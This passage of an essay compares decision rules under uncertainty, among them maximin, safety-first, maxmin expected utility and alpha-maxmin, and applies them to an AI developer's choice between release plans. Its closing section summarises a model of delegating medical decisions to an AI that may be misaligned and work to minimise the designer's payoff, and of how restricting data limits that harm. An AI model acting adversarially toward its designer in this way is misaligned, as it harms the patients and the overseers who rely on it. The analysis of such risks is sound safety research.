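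*Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) calls Roy's criterion the classic "safety-first" rule. Its weakness is that it treats all outcomes below the disaster level the same. With that level at 0, it would pick a 1 per cent probability of −1,000 over a 2 per cent probability of −1. The choice can also depend heavily on where the disaster level is set. If the investor moves it from 0 to −95, the −90 no longer counts as a disaster, and the rule picks D again.

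### Allowing some risk of ruin

A developer could also set a limit on the probability of ruin and choose the option with the highest expected payoff within that limit. Arzac's (1974) *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection* examines this method for investors, using the lower probability of ruin to break ties in expected wealth. Release B exceeds a limit of 2 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, both releases are allowed, and the developer chooses B if its success has a payoff of +20.

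Arzac's worry is that a fixed limit can lead to choices that make little sense for someone who cares only about expected wealth and the probability of ruin. In one example, three portfolios have these prospects:

| Portfolio | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | 35% | 0.89 |
| Middle | 55% | 0.97 |
| Riskiest | 75% | 1.12 |

A 60 per cent limit on the probability of ruin selects the middle portfolio. But an investor who tossed a coin between the outer two would also face a 55 per cent probability of ruin, and would have an expected wealth of about 1.0. Arzac instead proposes subtracting a fixed penalty from the investor's wealth whenever ruin occurs, and then maximising the expected result. At least one of the outer portfolios then scores better than the middle one, whatever the size of the penalty.

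### Expected payoff as the tie-breaker

The economist Itzhak Gilboa's rule keeps maximin as the first step but breaks ties differently. *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* (Gilboa, 1988) sets out conditions for a rule that considers both an option's expected utility and its minimum utility. Blume and colleagues describe the lexicographic version as applying maximin first, then a mix of maximin and expected utility. When two options' worst outcomes are equally bad, their minimum utilities are the same, so the rule selects the option with the higher expected utility.

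Gilboa offered the rule as an explanation of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people depart from expected utility theory. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. Gilboa's rule permits this combination. In the first choice the worst payoffs differ, so maximin selects the certain million. In the second, both gambles can pay nothing, and the chance of $5 million has the higher expected utility unless the extra $4 million is worth very little. The probability tie-breaker would instead select the 11 per cent chance of $1 million in the second choice,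 because it makes the chance of winning nothing one percentage point smaller.

The rules differ on the releases as follows, with payoffs taken at face value:

| Rule | A or B, both worth +10 if they succeed | A or B, with B worth +20 if it succeeds | D or E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability tie-breaker | A | A | D |
| Chipman, with ruin at −100 | A | A | D |
| Roy, with a disaster level of 0 | A | A | E |
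| 5% limit on payoffs below 0 | A | B | E |
| Gilboa | A | B | E |
| Expected payoff alone | A | B | E |

Expected payoff gives the better answer for D and E, and it can weigh a larger success against a larger chance of disaster. But using it only to break ties is somewhat odd. Someone who follows Gilboa's rule would accept a guaranteed payoff of −99 rather than release A, because −99 is slightly better than A's worst payoff. Yet when the worst payoffs are equal, they will accept four times the probability of disaster for an extra 10 points of success. If avoiding the worst outcome matters enough to justify the first choice, it is hard to see why its probability should matter so little in the second. The probability tie-breaker at least gives the worst outcome priority both when comparing payoffs and when breaking ties.

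Expected payoff also requires more information, because the developer has to judge how bad an incident is relative to how good a success is. If an incident is valued at −100, B has the higher expected payoff only when its success is worth more than about 13.4. That threshold rises to about 41.6 for an incident at −1,000 and about 323 for one at −10,000. A developer who can't put a precise number on the incident, but is confident that it is at least as bad as −1,000, can still conclude that A has the higher expected payoff whenever B's success is worth less than 41.6.

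## Is it consistent to ignore probabilities first and use them second?

People usually defend maximin by saying that someone who doesn't know how probable the outcomes are cannot average over them. But the probability tie-breaker requires some knowledge of those probabilities. If a developer can tell that an incident is less probable under release A than under release B, why did it ignore probability when it compared the worst payoffs? And if it knows too little to use probability there, how can it use probability to break the tie?

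The objection assumes that the lack of probabilities is what justifies maximin, but that lack isn't enough on its own. As Hubin argued in *Minimizing Maximin* (1980), it counts against maximising expected utility but leaves many other rules available, such as maximax, which picks the option with the highest possible payoff. A defender of maximin still has to explain why pessimism is wiser than optimism.

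### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls offered an explanation in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would hold in it, and argued that they should use maximin. Rawls did not recommend the rule for ordinary decisions. It suits situations that combine three features:

- The chooser has no basis, or a very insecure one, for estimating probabilities.
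- The chooser cares little about any gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the missing probabilities only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two features. This answers the objection directly, since someone who uses maximin because it guarantees an acceptable result still has that reason after learning a good deal about the probabilities.

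The encyclopedia adapts an example from Rawls in which one lottery pays either 0 or 100 and another pays either 0.01 or 1. Maximin recommends the second. That would normally be absurd, but it makes sense if the player needs 0.01 to stay alive, even if the player knows that the first lottery pays 100 nine times out of ten. If neither lottery guarantees the 0.01, the player should pick the one more likely to pay it. The player's aim in both cases is to stay alive, which is why probability is irrelevant when one option is sure to achieve that aim and decisive when none is.

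Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* compares this outlook to a saint's view of salvation, in which damnation is unacceptable and salvation is exactly enough. It finds nothing irrational in this view. In effect, the saint applies only the first step of Chipman's rule and maximises the probability of avoiding ruin.

This makes the two uses of probability consistent, but it supports a slightly different rule. If −100 is unacceptable, the developer should choose A over B, as under the tie-breaker. But suppose a third release has a worst payoff of −101 and an even lower probability of an incident than A. Someone who only wants to avoid unacceptable outcomes would choose it, but under maximin its lower worst payoff rules it out before probabilities are compared. Rawls's reasoning therefore supports something like Roy's safety-first rule, with the disaster level set at the lowest acceptable payoff.

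Hubin makes a related objection to leximin, Rawls's own tie-breaking rule, which ranks payoffs of 5, 6 and 8 above payoffs of 5, 5 and 36. If the chooser needs 5 and cares little about more, the gain from 5 to 6 shouldn't matter. If it does matter, it is hard to see why the gain from 8 to 36 shouldn't. The argument for maximin doesn't establish how to break a tie, so a tie-breaker needs a separate justification, which stochastic dominance provides for releases A and B.

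### Probability before the first step

Hubin also shows that Rawls's argument already depends on a judgement about probability. In this example, the payoffs measure how much the chooser values each result:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | −7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Option 2 | −8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Option 3 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

Option 3 is at most 0.6 worse than the others in states 2 and 3, and at least 12 better in state 1. Hubin calls this *quasi-dominance* and considers it a good reason to choose option 3 if the probability of state 1 is not negligible. With these payoffs, option 3 has the highest expected payoff whenever that probability is above about 4.4 per cent, however the rest is divided between states 2 and 3. If the probability were one in a million, option 1 would be better. The chooser therefore needs some reason to think the probability of state 1 isn't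 tiny, but doesn't need to know what it is.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made a similar requirement explicit, that threats must be realistic, in a 2006 article on the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious threat is no excuse for failing to prevent it. In his example, one choice brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the probabilities would be wise to take the second. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that Gardiner adopts Rawls's three conditions and adds the realism requirement as a fourth. Without it, anyone who could imagine a disaster could demand precautions against it.

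Sunstein finds this puzzling, because someone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability, if only that it is trivial. One solution is to separate plausibility from probability, as the philosopher David Resnik does. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as an analogy or a precedent, even if it is almost impossible. This keeps probability out of the screening, but it also readmits the far-fetched disasters that Gardiner's condition was meant to exclude.

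Jon Elster, a social theorist, defended maximin for choices in which the options have equally good best outcomes. In *Risk, uncertainty and nuclear power* (1979), he compared nuclear power with fossil fuels and found that nuclear power's worst outcome is worse. In a later book, he set aside sun, wind and water as too doubtful to be more than "interesting side options". Sunstein asks what implicit probability judgement lay behind that remark.

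Releases A and B meet Elster's condition, since both have a best payoff of +10. But Elster thought it rational under uncertainty "to act as if the worst that can happen is bound to happen", and a developer who treats an incident as bound to happen under both releases has no reason to care that it is less probable under A. To use the tie-breaker, the developer has to understand maximin as a way of setting priorities, without pretending that the worst outcome is certain.

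Other rules for cases where nobody knows the probabilities may also rely on probability. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine *robust satisficing*, which favours policies that perform acceptably across a wide range of possible futures. Comparing two such ranges requires some measure of their size, and they suspect that this measure is implicitly a uniform probability distribution. The probability tie-breaker at least uses probabilities explicitly.

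If a developer uses probability to decide which incidents to list, it can hardly be inconsistent to use it again when two releases tie. It is harder to explain why maximin ignores probability between those two steps, treating a listed incident the same whether its probability is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### Knowing which incident is likelier

A developer may also know which of two incidents is more probable without knowing how probable either is. Kelsey (1993), in *Choice under Partial Uncertainty*, studied decision makers who believe that some states are more likely than others but have no numerical probabilities. Three main kinds of rule remain possible for them: rules like maximin, rules like maximax, and choosing the option with the best outcome in the most likely state. A developer can therefore hold such comparative beliefs and still use maximin.

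To choose between releases A and B, the developer only needs to know which of the two states in which they differ is more probable. But ranking individual states doesn't always settle which release is safer. Suppose that, apart from states in which both fail, B ends in an incident in one state, with a probability of 4 per cent, and a third release does so in either of two other states, with probabilities of 3 per cent each. B's state is the most probable of the three, but the third release is more dangerous because its two states have a combined probability of 6 per cent. The developer therefore needs to compare whole events. *Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) describes one way to do so, in which one event ranks as at least as likely as another if it is at least as probable under every distribution in a set of priors. If the distributions order the two events differently,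 neither ranks above the other.

A developer can know which outcomes are more likely under each release and still lack the comparison between releases that the tie-breaker needs. In *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information* (2012), Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester model each action as a list of its possible outcomes from most to least likely, with no way to compare likelihoods across actions. If success is more likely than an incident under both releases, A and B have identical lists and are indistinguishable in the model, even if an incident is four times as probable under B.

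A developer who has this comparison, but no numbers, cannot calculate expected payoffs. If a successful release to everyone were worth +20 instead of +10, the developer couldn't tell which release was better on average. The tie-breaker then lets the developer use the little it knows. Other rules for ambiguity also allow for such knowledge. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) discusses rules that take a weighted average of an option's best and worst expected utility. The economist Nicholas Stern, whom Farber quotes, allows the weight on the worst to reflect a "hunch" about which probabilities are more plausible.

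### Does maximin require infinite risk aversion?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York with two job offers: a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight, which might crash. Maximin requires taking the New York job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or get married. He accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where expected utility theory would recommend something about as good.

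Another economist, Richard Musgrave, put the objection in terms of attitudes to risk. People might well give up part of a guaranteed minimum for the prospect of larger gains, and only infinite risk aversion would rule this out. When the probabilities are known, a standard formula shows what "infinite" means here. Suppose someone maximises expected utility, with the utility of a payoff v given by

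u(v) = −e^(−av),

where a larger a means greater risk aversion. An option's expected utility is then minus the sum of p × e^(−av) over its possible payoffs, where p is the probability of each payoff. As a grows, the term for the worst payoff outweighs all the others. If two options have different worst payoffs, a large enough a favours the one whose worst payoff is higher. If the worst payoffs are equal, it favours the one whose worst payoff is less probable.

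Maximin followed by the probability tie-breaker is therefore what expected utility theory approaches as risk aversion increases without limit. This counts strongly against the charge of inconsistency, because a person could follow both steps for a single reason, their aversion to risk, though that aversion would have to be extreme.

Rawls (1974) answered in *Reply to Alexander and Musgrave* that risk aversion was a consequence of the argument, not an assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the point with insurance. People who buy it needn't be timid, because it can be sensible for anyone to protect certain fundamental interests. Even a keen gambler would have reason not to stake the freedom to gamble.

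Sunstein replies that a choice cannot reveal infinite risk aversion if there are no probabilities. The objection assumes that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign to outcomes. Sunstein accepts that choices reveal subjective probabilities, but says this is also true of two pet Labradors, and doesn't think it removes the uncertainty that dogs or people face. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the probability that artificial intelligence will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent.

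But Sunstein distinguishes this "pure" uncertainty, which is rare, from *bounded uncertainty*, in which the decision maker knows a probability lies between two limits. If the limits are 1 and 99 per cent, they know almost nothing, while limits of 1.99 and 2 per cent are close to a known probability. Sunstein concedes that the charge of excessive risk aversion can succeed when every probability within the limits is small, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

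Because of this concession, better evidence for breaking the tie weakens Sunstein's defence of using maximin in the first place. If a developer knows only that A is safer than B, either probability could be large, so the developer can still use Sunstein's answer. That answer is harder to rely on if the developer puts the probability of an incident at 1 to 2 per cent under A and 1 to 5 per cent under B.

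### A hundredth of a point

Suppose one plan has a 50 per cent probability of −100, and another has a 0.001 per cent probability of −100.01. Both otherwise yield +10. Their expected values are −45 and almost +10. Maximin selects the first plan because its worst outcome is 0.01 higher. If the second plan's worst outcome were exactly −100, the plans would tie and the tie-breaker would select the second.

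An expected utility maximiser with the utility function above would choose the first plan only if a were above about 1,082. Someone that cautious would accept a sure loss of 1 point to avoid a one in 10⁴⁶⁹ chance of losing 2 points.

Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity. Blume and colleagues state the usual condition, which is that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r must be exactly as good as q. In Harsanyi's example, continuity requires that some chance of dying in a crash make the Chicago job exactly as attractive as staying in New York. Under maximin no such chance exists, because the Chicago job is better if the chance is zero and worse if it is any higher.

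Preferences can be coherent without continuity. Blume and colleagues report the argument that theorists may have adopted this condition more for mathematical convenience than because people behave as it requires. Without it, the remaining conditions of expected utility theory allow a series of utility functions, each of which matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Upward lexicographic dominance, the extended form of the tie-breaker, works this way. It ranks all options in a single order, and adding the same chance of an incident to two options never changes their ranking.

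But the condition concerns tiny probabilities, and the plans above also differ by a tiny payoff. A defender might say that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could compensate for them, which is how the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition about caring little for gains. This could justify giving up any amount of profit to avoid a catastrophe, but not accepting a 50 per cent chance of one catastrophe to avoid a minute chance of another that is almost exactly as bad.

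Sunstein would ask how much the difference between the worst outcomes matters, and what the decision maker gives up to avoid the worse one. If one option leads to 10 or −5 and another to 15 or −6, the first is the maximin choice. Sunstein finds that choice reasonable if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it hardly matters. A developer who took this advice would treat worst outcomes of −100 and −100.01 as tied and choose the option whose worst outcome is far less probable.

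### When near-ties count as ties

Suppose the developer treats worst payoffs as tied whenever they differ by no more than 1 point. It has three plans, each of which pays +10 if nothing goes wrong:

| | Worst payoff | Probability of worst payoff | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan F | −100 | 3% | 6.7 |
| Plan G | −100.6 | 2% | 7.8 |
| Plan H | −101.2 | 1% | 8.9 |

The worst payoffs of F and G differ by 0.6, so the plans tie, and G wins because its worst payoff is less probable. G and H also differ by 0.6, and H wins for the same reason. But F and H differ by 1.2, which is too much for a tie, so F wins under maximin. The developer therefore prefers G to F, H to G, and F to H, so whichever plan it chooses, it prefers another.

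The developer could avoid the cycle by sorting worst payoffs into fixed bands and treating those in the same band as equal. The choice then depends on where the top band ends. If it ends at −100.5, it contains only F, so the developer chooses F. If it ends at −101, it contains F and G, and the developer chooses G. If it ends at −102, it contains all three, and the developer chooses H. The bands also bring back the original problem, because a tiny difference in payoff can still move a plan across a boundary.

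Another approach is to find the highest worst payoff on offer, keep every plan whose worst payoff is within 1 point of it, and choose the one whose worst payoff is least probable. With all three plans available, this keeps F and G and picks G. But if F is withdrawn, the highest worst payoff is G's −100.6, and H is now within 1 point of it. The developer then switches from G to H, even though it wasn't going to choose F.

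A defender can insist on exact ties. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because two releases of the same model may lead to the same incident, leaving the developer only one outcome to score. If the developer doesn't care about a difference of 0.6, it should score F the same as G, and G the same as H. All three plans then tie, and H wins without a cycle.

If the developer does care about the difference, it has to decide how much extra probability of disaster it would accept to make the disaster slightly less bad. Comparing expected payoffs is one way to decide, and it also favours H, but a developer who makes that trade-off is no longer using maximin.

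## What if the probabilities are known only as ranges?

To break an exact tie, the developer has to know which release is less likely to end in a severe incident. Ranges of probability are enough for this if they don't overlap. If the probability is 1 to 2 per cent under release A and 3 to 5 per cent under release B, A is safer wherever the true figures fall within those ranges.

Suppose, though, that the developer has run several vetted releases before but has never opened a model to everyone. It puts the probability of an incident at 3 to 5 per cent under A and, with much less to go on, at 0 to 7 per cent under B. With the payoffs unchanged at −100 and +10, the expected payoff at probability q is still 10 − 110q:

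| | Probability of an incident | Lowest expected payoff | Expected payoff at the midpoint | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 3% to 5% | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Release B | 0% to 7% | 2.3 | 6.15 | 10 |

A's lowest expected payoff is higher than B's, but B's expected payoff is higher at the midpoint and top of their ranges. When ranges overlap like this, "less probable" has no single meaning, so the developer first has to decide how to compare the ranges.

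### Judging each release by its lowest expected payoff

Maxmin expected utility compares the lowest expected payoffs, so it favours A. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) set out the theory in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper published in a journal in 1989. They start from another of Ellsberg's thought experiments, with two urns of 100 balls each. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the second urn, although the two must add up to one.

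Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about the second urn to settle on one probability distribution. They consider a set of priors instead, and value each bet by its lowest expected payoff over that set. If the set covered every mix from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either colour would be worth only as much as a known 30 per cent chance of winning. In general, if C is the set of priors, the value of option x is

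min over P in C of E_P[v(x, s)],

where E_P is the expected value under distribution P.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit this formula exactly when they meet certain conditions. Most are familiar from expected utility theory, such as ranking all options in a consistent order and never ranking an option below another if it is at least as good in every state. The main change is to independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change their ranking. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same result in every state. They also add *uncertainty aversion*, the condition that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either.

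This last condition is there because mixing can cancel out ambiguity. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains.

By the same reasoning, maxmin expected utility can rank tossing a coin between the two releases above choosing either one. Suppose there is a 6 per cent probability of a serious flaw. The flaw is either one that only an outsider would exploit, which makes B the dangerous release, or one that only wide use would expose in time, which makes A the dangerous one. The developer has no idea how the 6 per cent divides between the two, so each release has an incident probability of 0 to 6 per cent and a lowest expected payoff of 3.4. If the developer tosses a coin, the probability of an incident is 3 per cent however the 6 per cent divides, and the expected payoff is 6.7. The advice to toss a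 coin is awkward, because once the coin has landed, the developer is left with one of the releases it had just ranked lower.

### How the tie breaks, and how it returns

When two releases have the same two possible payoffs, each has its lowest expected payoff when the probability of an incident is at the top of its range. Maxmin expected utility therefore gives the same result as applying the probability tie-breaker to the upper limits of the ranges. In the example, the upper limit is 5 per cent for A and 7 per cent for the other release, so maxmin expected utility favours A without a separate rule for the tie.

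The two rules can still select different options when the payoffs for success differ. If a successful release to everyone is worth +20, B's lowest expected payoff rises to 11.6, above A's 4.5. Maxmin expected utility now selects B, while the probability tie-breaker, applied to the upper limits, still selects A.

Looking only at the upper limits can also miss differences in safety. Suppose the probability of an incident is 1 to 5 per cent under A and exactly 5 per cent under B. Both have a lowest expected payoff of 4.5, so maxmin expected utility ranks them equally, even though A is never more dangerous than B and may be much safer. Maximin has a similar defect because it compares only the worst payoffs.

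The original tie returns if the developer can't exclude any probability from 0 to 1. Smaller changes can also alter the choice. If a reviewer thinks of one more way for a vetted customer to cause an incident, and this raises A's upper limit from 5 to 8 per cent, the choice moves from A to B. This happens even if the reviewer thinks the new scenario very unlikely, because the rule ignores how plausible each prior in the set is. Anyone who uses the rule therefore has to be able to defend the upper limits, which are often the least certain part of an estimate.

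A range can also reflect how cautious the assessor is. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, point out that a larger set of priors can mean either that a person has less information or that they choose more cautiously. If one team assesses release A and a more cautious team assesses release B, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent may come mostly from the teams rather than the releases.

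Schmidt (2019), in *Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets*, offers a way to find out what range a person is actually using. The person chooses between three lottery tickets for the same prize. The first wins with probability t if the event happens, the second wins with probability 1 − t if it doesn't, and the third wins with probability t(1 − t) either way. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility, and thinks the event has a probability between a and b, values the first ticket at a × t and the second at (1 − b)(1 − t). The third ticket is therefore the best whenever 1 − t is between a and b, so an observer can recover both limits by varying t and noting when the person takes it. For release A, an assessor whose range really was 3 to 5 per cent would take the third ticket whenever t was between 95 and 97 per cent. Someone with a single probability would never strictly prefer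 the third ticket.

### Giving weight to the highest expected payoff

Maxmin expected utility is the most cautious way to use a given set of priors. A less cautious rule, *α-maxmin*, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected payoffs:

α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff).

The weight α is between 0 and 1. At 1 the rule is maxmin expected utility, and at 0 it considers only the highest expected payoff. The two releases score as follows:

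| Weight on the lowest expected payoff (α) | Release A | Release B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 10 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.15 | B |
| 0.6 | 5.38 | 5.38 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 4.94 | 3.84 | A |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.3 | A |

For any α, A scores 6.7 − 2.2α and B scores 10 − 7.7α, so the scores are equal when α is 0.6. Comparing midpoints is the same as setting α to 0.5.

The rule still switches from B to A when α is 0.6, even if an incident has a payoff of −1,000,000. The weight α in effect picks a point in each range, 3 + 2α per cent for A and 7α per cent for B, and the rule favours the release with the lower figure. Both figures are 4.2 per cent when α is 0.6. Since the releases have the same two payoffs, a worse incident does not change which one the rule favours at a given α. A developer who wants to be more careful with worse incidents has to raise α.

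The choice between A and B therefore depends on α, which no evidence about the releases can determine. Some theorists have tried to give α a firmer basis by deriving it from people's preferences. In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002) separate the ambiguity a person perceives from their attitude to it. They count one option as *unambiguously* preferred to another if the ranking never reverses when both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third option. From these preferences they derive a set of priors, and the weight on the lowest expected payoff then measures the person's aversion to ambiguity. In their general model, this weight can vary from one option to another. They obtain a constant α by adding the condition that two options are equally good if the same range of sure payoffs could match each of them.

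This derivation doesn't work for tables as simple as the ones used here. In *The α-MEU Model*, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) showed that with a finite number of states, α-maxmin preferences satisfy those conditions only if α is 0 or 1. A developer can still apply the formula with a weight of 0.6 to ranges from test results, but it can't cite those conditions to justify this.

### Rules that sometimes give no answer

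A developer could also decline to call either release safer until the evidence is clearer. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) proposes a rule of this kind. It ranks one option above another only if its lowest and highest expected payoffs are both at least as high as the other's, and at least one is higher. If two releases have the same payoffs, the rule compares both ends of their ranges for the probability of an incident. A's range has the lower maximum and B's has the lower minimum, so the rule leaves them unranked.

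Bardier and colleagues compare their rule with two stricter ones. The economist Truman Bewley's rule requires one option to have an expected payoff at least as high as the other's under every prior in the set. A rule from Echenique and colleagues requires the lowest expected payoff of one option to be at least as high as the highest of the other, which for the releases means that the ranges overlap at most at a single point. Here is how the different comparisons treat the present example and an earlier one, in which the probability of an incident was 1 to 2 per cent under A and 1 to 5 per cent under B:

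| What the developer compares | A 3–5%, B 0–7% | A 1–2%, B 1–5% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limits | A | A |
| Midpoints | B | A |
| Lower limits | B | Tie |
| Both limits | No answer | A |
| Probabilities under every prior | No answer | Depends on the set of priors |
| Whether the ranges overlap | No answer | No answer |

Bardier and colleagues describe the choice between such rules as a trade-off between conviction and decisiveness. Their own rule ranks more pairs of options than the other two, but with less conviction in each ranking. They also show that, under certain conditions, extending it to rank every pair gives α-maxmin. The choice under α-maxmin depends on α only when different releases are better at the two limits of the range.

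*Objective and Subjective Rationality* considers Bewley's rule and maxmin expected utility together. It defines a choice as "objectively rational" if its expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. If the probability of the worst outcome is 3 to 5 per cent for A and 0 to 7 per cent for B, choosing A is subjectively rational, but neither choice is objectively rational. A developer that picks A can fairly say that it is being cautious, but not that its evidence shows A to be safer.

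The entry "Depends on the set of priors" is needed because two ranges do not show which pairs of probabilities the developer considers possible. In the second example, the developer may think it possible that the probability is 2 per cent under A and 1 per cent under B, in which case B is safer under at least one prior. But the developer may instead have reason to think that whatever makes A dangerous makes B at least as dangerous. Then A is no more likely to fail than B under any of the priors, although the two ranges are unchanged.

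### When one release fails only if the other does

Suppose that every event that would cause an incident under release A would also cause one under release B. The bad events for A are then *nested* in the bad events for B. If a flaw dangerous under both plans has probability p₁, and a flaw that only an outsider would exploit has probability p₂, then

q(A) = p₁ and q(B) = p₁ + p₂.

q(A) can't be higher than q(B) whatever values p₁ and p₂ have, so the developer can choose A however wide the ranges are. The protective criterion relies on the same fact to break a worst-case tie.

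With equal payoffs for success, A also does at least as well as B in every state. Ghirardato and colleagues count such an option as unambiguously preferred, even if the payoffs of both options depend on ambiguous events. They note that this conclusion doesn't follow from theories that classify individual events as ambiguous or unambiguous. We can therefore be certain how two releases compare even when the chance of disaster from each is very uncertain.

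If the bad events are nested, so that A causes an incident only in cases where B would too, A can't be the more dangerous release, even if we know nothing about the probabilities. Maxmin expected utility and α-maxmin would leave the two releases tied, whatever the value of α, because if the probability of an incident could be anything from 0 to 1 under both, they have the same lowest and highest expected payoffs.

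Nesting also limits which ranges make sense together. If A's bad events are nested in B's, B can't have a range of 0 to 7 per cent while A has a range of 3 to 5 per cent, because B's probability must be at least as high as A's. A developer who became convinced of the nesting would have to raise B's lower limit to at least 3 per cent. The ranges would still overlap, but B would no longer have the lower midpoint.

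A wider release includes all the customers in a limited release and adds others, but the limited release is nested in the wider one only if the extra users change nothing about what happens with the original customers. This condition can fail in several ways. Wide use may expose a flaw early enough for the developer to fix it before a vetted customer sets it off. The developer may trust vetted customers with a version that refuses fewer requests, letting them do things with it that nobody could do under the wider release. Shutting people out can also contribute to an incident. For example, a hospital without access can't use the model to find a hole in its own software before an attacker does.

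The developer can remove some of these differences by giving vetted customers the same version of the model under both plans, with the same limits and monitoring. It can also pay for extra testing under the limited release, to learn some of what wide use would have revealed. But it would be hard to show that no possible incident depends on the release being limited.

Fortunately, the comparison doesn't need perfect nesting, as long as the events that are bad only for B are more probable than those that are bad only for A. Suppose the developer has these ranges, and any combination of values within them is possible:

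| Type of flaw | Probability |
|---|---|
| Causes an incident under either release | 0% to 50% |
| Causes an incident only under B | 1% to 3% |
| Causes an incident only under A | 0% to 0.5% |

The probability of an incident is then 0 to 50.5 per cent under A and 1 to 53 per cent under B. A is safer by at least half a percentage point under every prior, because the large uncertainty about the shared flaw affects both releases equally. The two ranges alone don't show this, because they overlap. A developer with limited time would do better to study how the releases differ than to estimate the total danger of each.

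### Delegating to an AI that may be working against you

In the examples so far, the danger comes from flaws and from the people who exploit them. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider a designer who wants to hand decisions to an AI system but doesn't know whether it shares their aims or opposes them. In their medical model, treating a patient has a payoff of +1 if the treatment works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients. The AI has more detailed data and knows how those data relate to success. An aligned AI uses this knowledge to maximize the designer's payoff, and a misaligned AI uses it to minimize that payoff.

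Before the AI starts, the designer can fix the share of each group that will receive treatment, so that the AI chooses only which patients receive it. The designer can also restrict how much the data can reveal about a patient's chance of success. For each combination of these limits, Fudenberg and Liang work out the expected payoff in a best case, where the AI is aligned and the unknown facts about patients are as favourable as possible, and in a worst case, where the AI is misaligned and those facts are as unfavourable as possible. The designer then takes a weighted average of the two payoffs, as in α-maxmin.

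One of their examples is a group in which the treatment works for 4/9 of patients, and a designer who puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case:

| Design | Worst case | Best case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the AI out and treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give it unrestricted data and treat 4/9 of patients | −4/9 | 4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restrict the data so that every patient's chance of success is at least 1/3, and treat 1/6 of patients | −1/18 | 1/6 | 1/36 |

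With unrestricted data, an aligned AI picks exactly the patients the treatment helps, while a misaligned AI picks only patients the treatment doesn't help. With restricted data, even a misaligned AI can't avoid helping a third of the patients it picks. The third design is the best available to this designer.

Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available pairs of payoffs the *risk-reward frontier*. On this frontier, the designer can improve the best case only by making the worst case worse. If the data are unrestricted, the frontier is a straight line on which each unit gained in the best case lowers the worst case by one unit. The designer then relies on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below one half, and excludes it if the weight is above one half. Restricting the data improves the trade-off. The third design raises the best-case payoff by 1/6 and lowers the worst-case payoff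 by only 1/18, a ratio of three to one.

As the weight on the worst case rises, the designer stops relying on the AI first in the groups where the treatment's success rate is furthest from one half. In an example with three age groups, the success rate is 10 per cent for patients over 75, 70 per cent for those aged 40 to 75, and 4/9 for those aged 18 to 39. The designer stops relying on the AI at a weight of about 0.56 for the oldest group, about 0.71 for the middle group and 0.9 for the youngest. The designer already does fairly well without help in groups where most patients clearly should or clearly shouldn't have the treatment, and the damage that a misaligned AI could do in those groups is harder to limit.

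A designer who cares only about the worst case does not use the AI in any group. Instead, they treat everyone in a group if the treatment usually works there and nobody if it usually doesn't. In this model, the designer can assume so little that planning for the worst case means treating misalignment as certain, just as maxmin expected utility does when the probability of misalignment could be anything from 0 to 1.

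Evidence about alignment could change this. Suppose the designer knew that the probability of misalignment was at most m, and kept the model's assumption that the facts are favourable if the AI is aligned and unfavourable if it isn't. The lowest expected payoff of a design would then be

m × (worst case) + (1 − m) × (best case),

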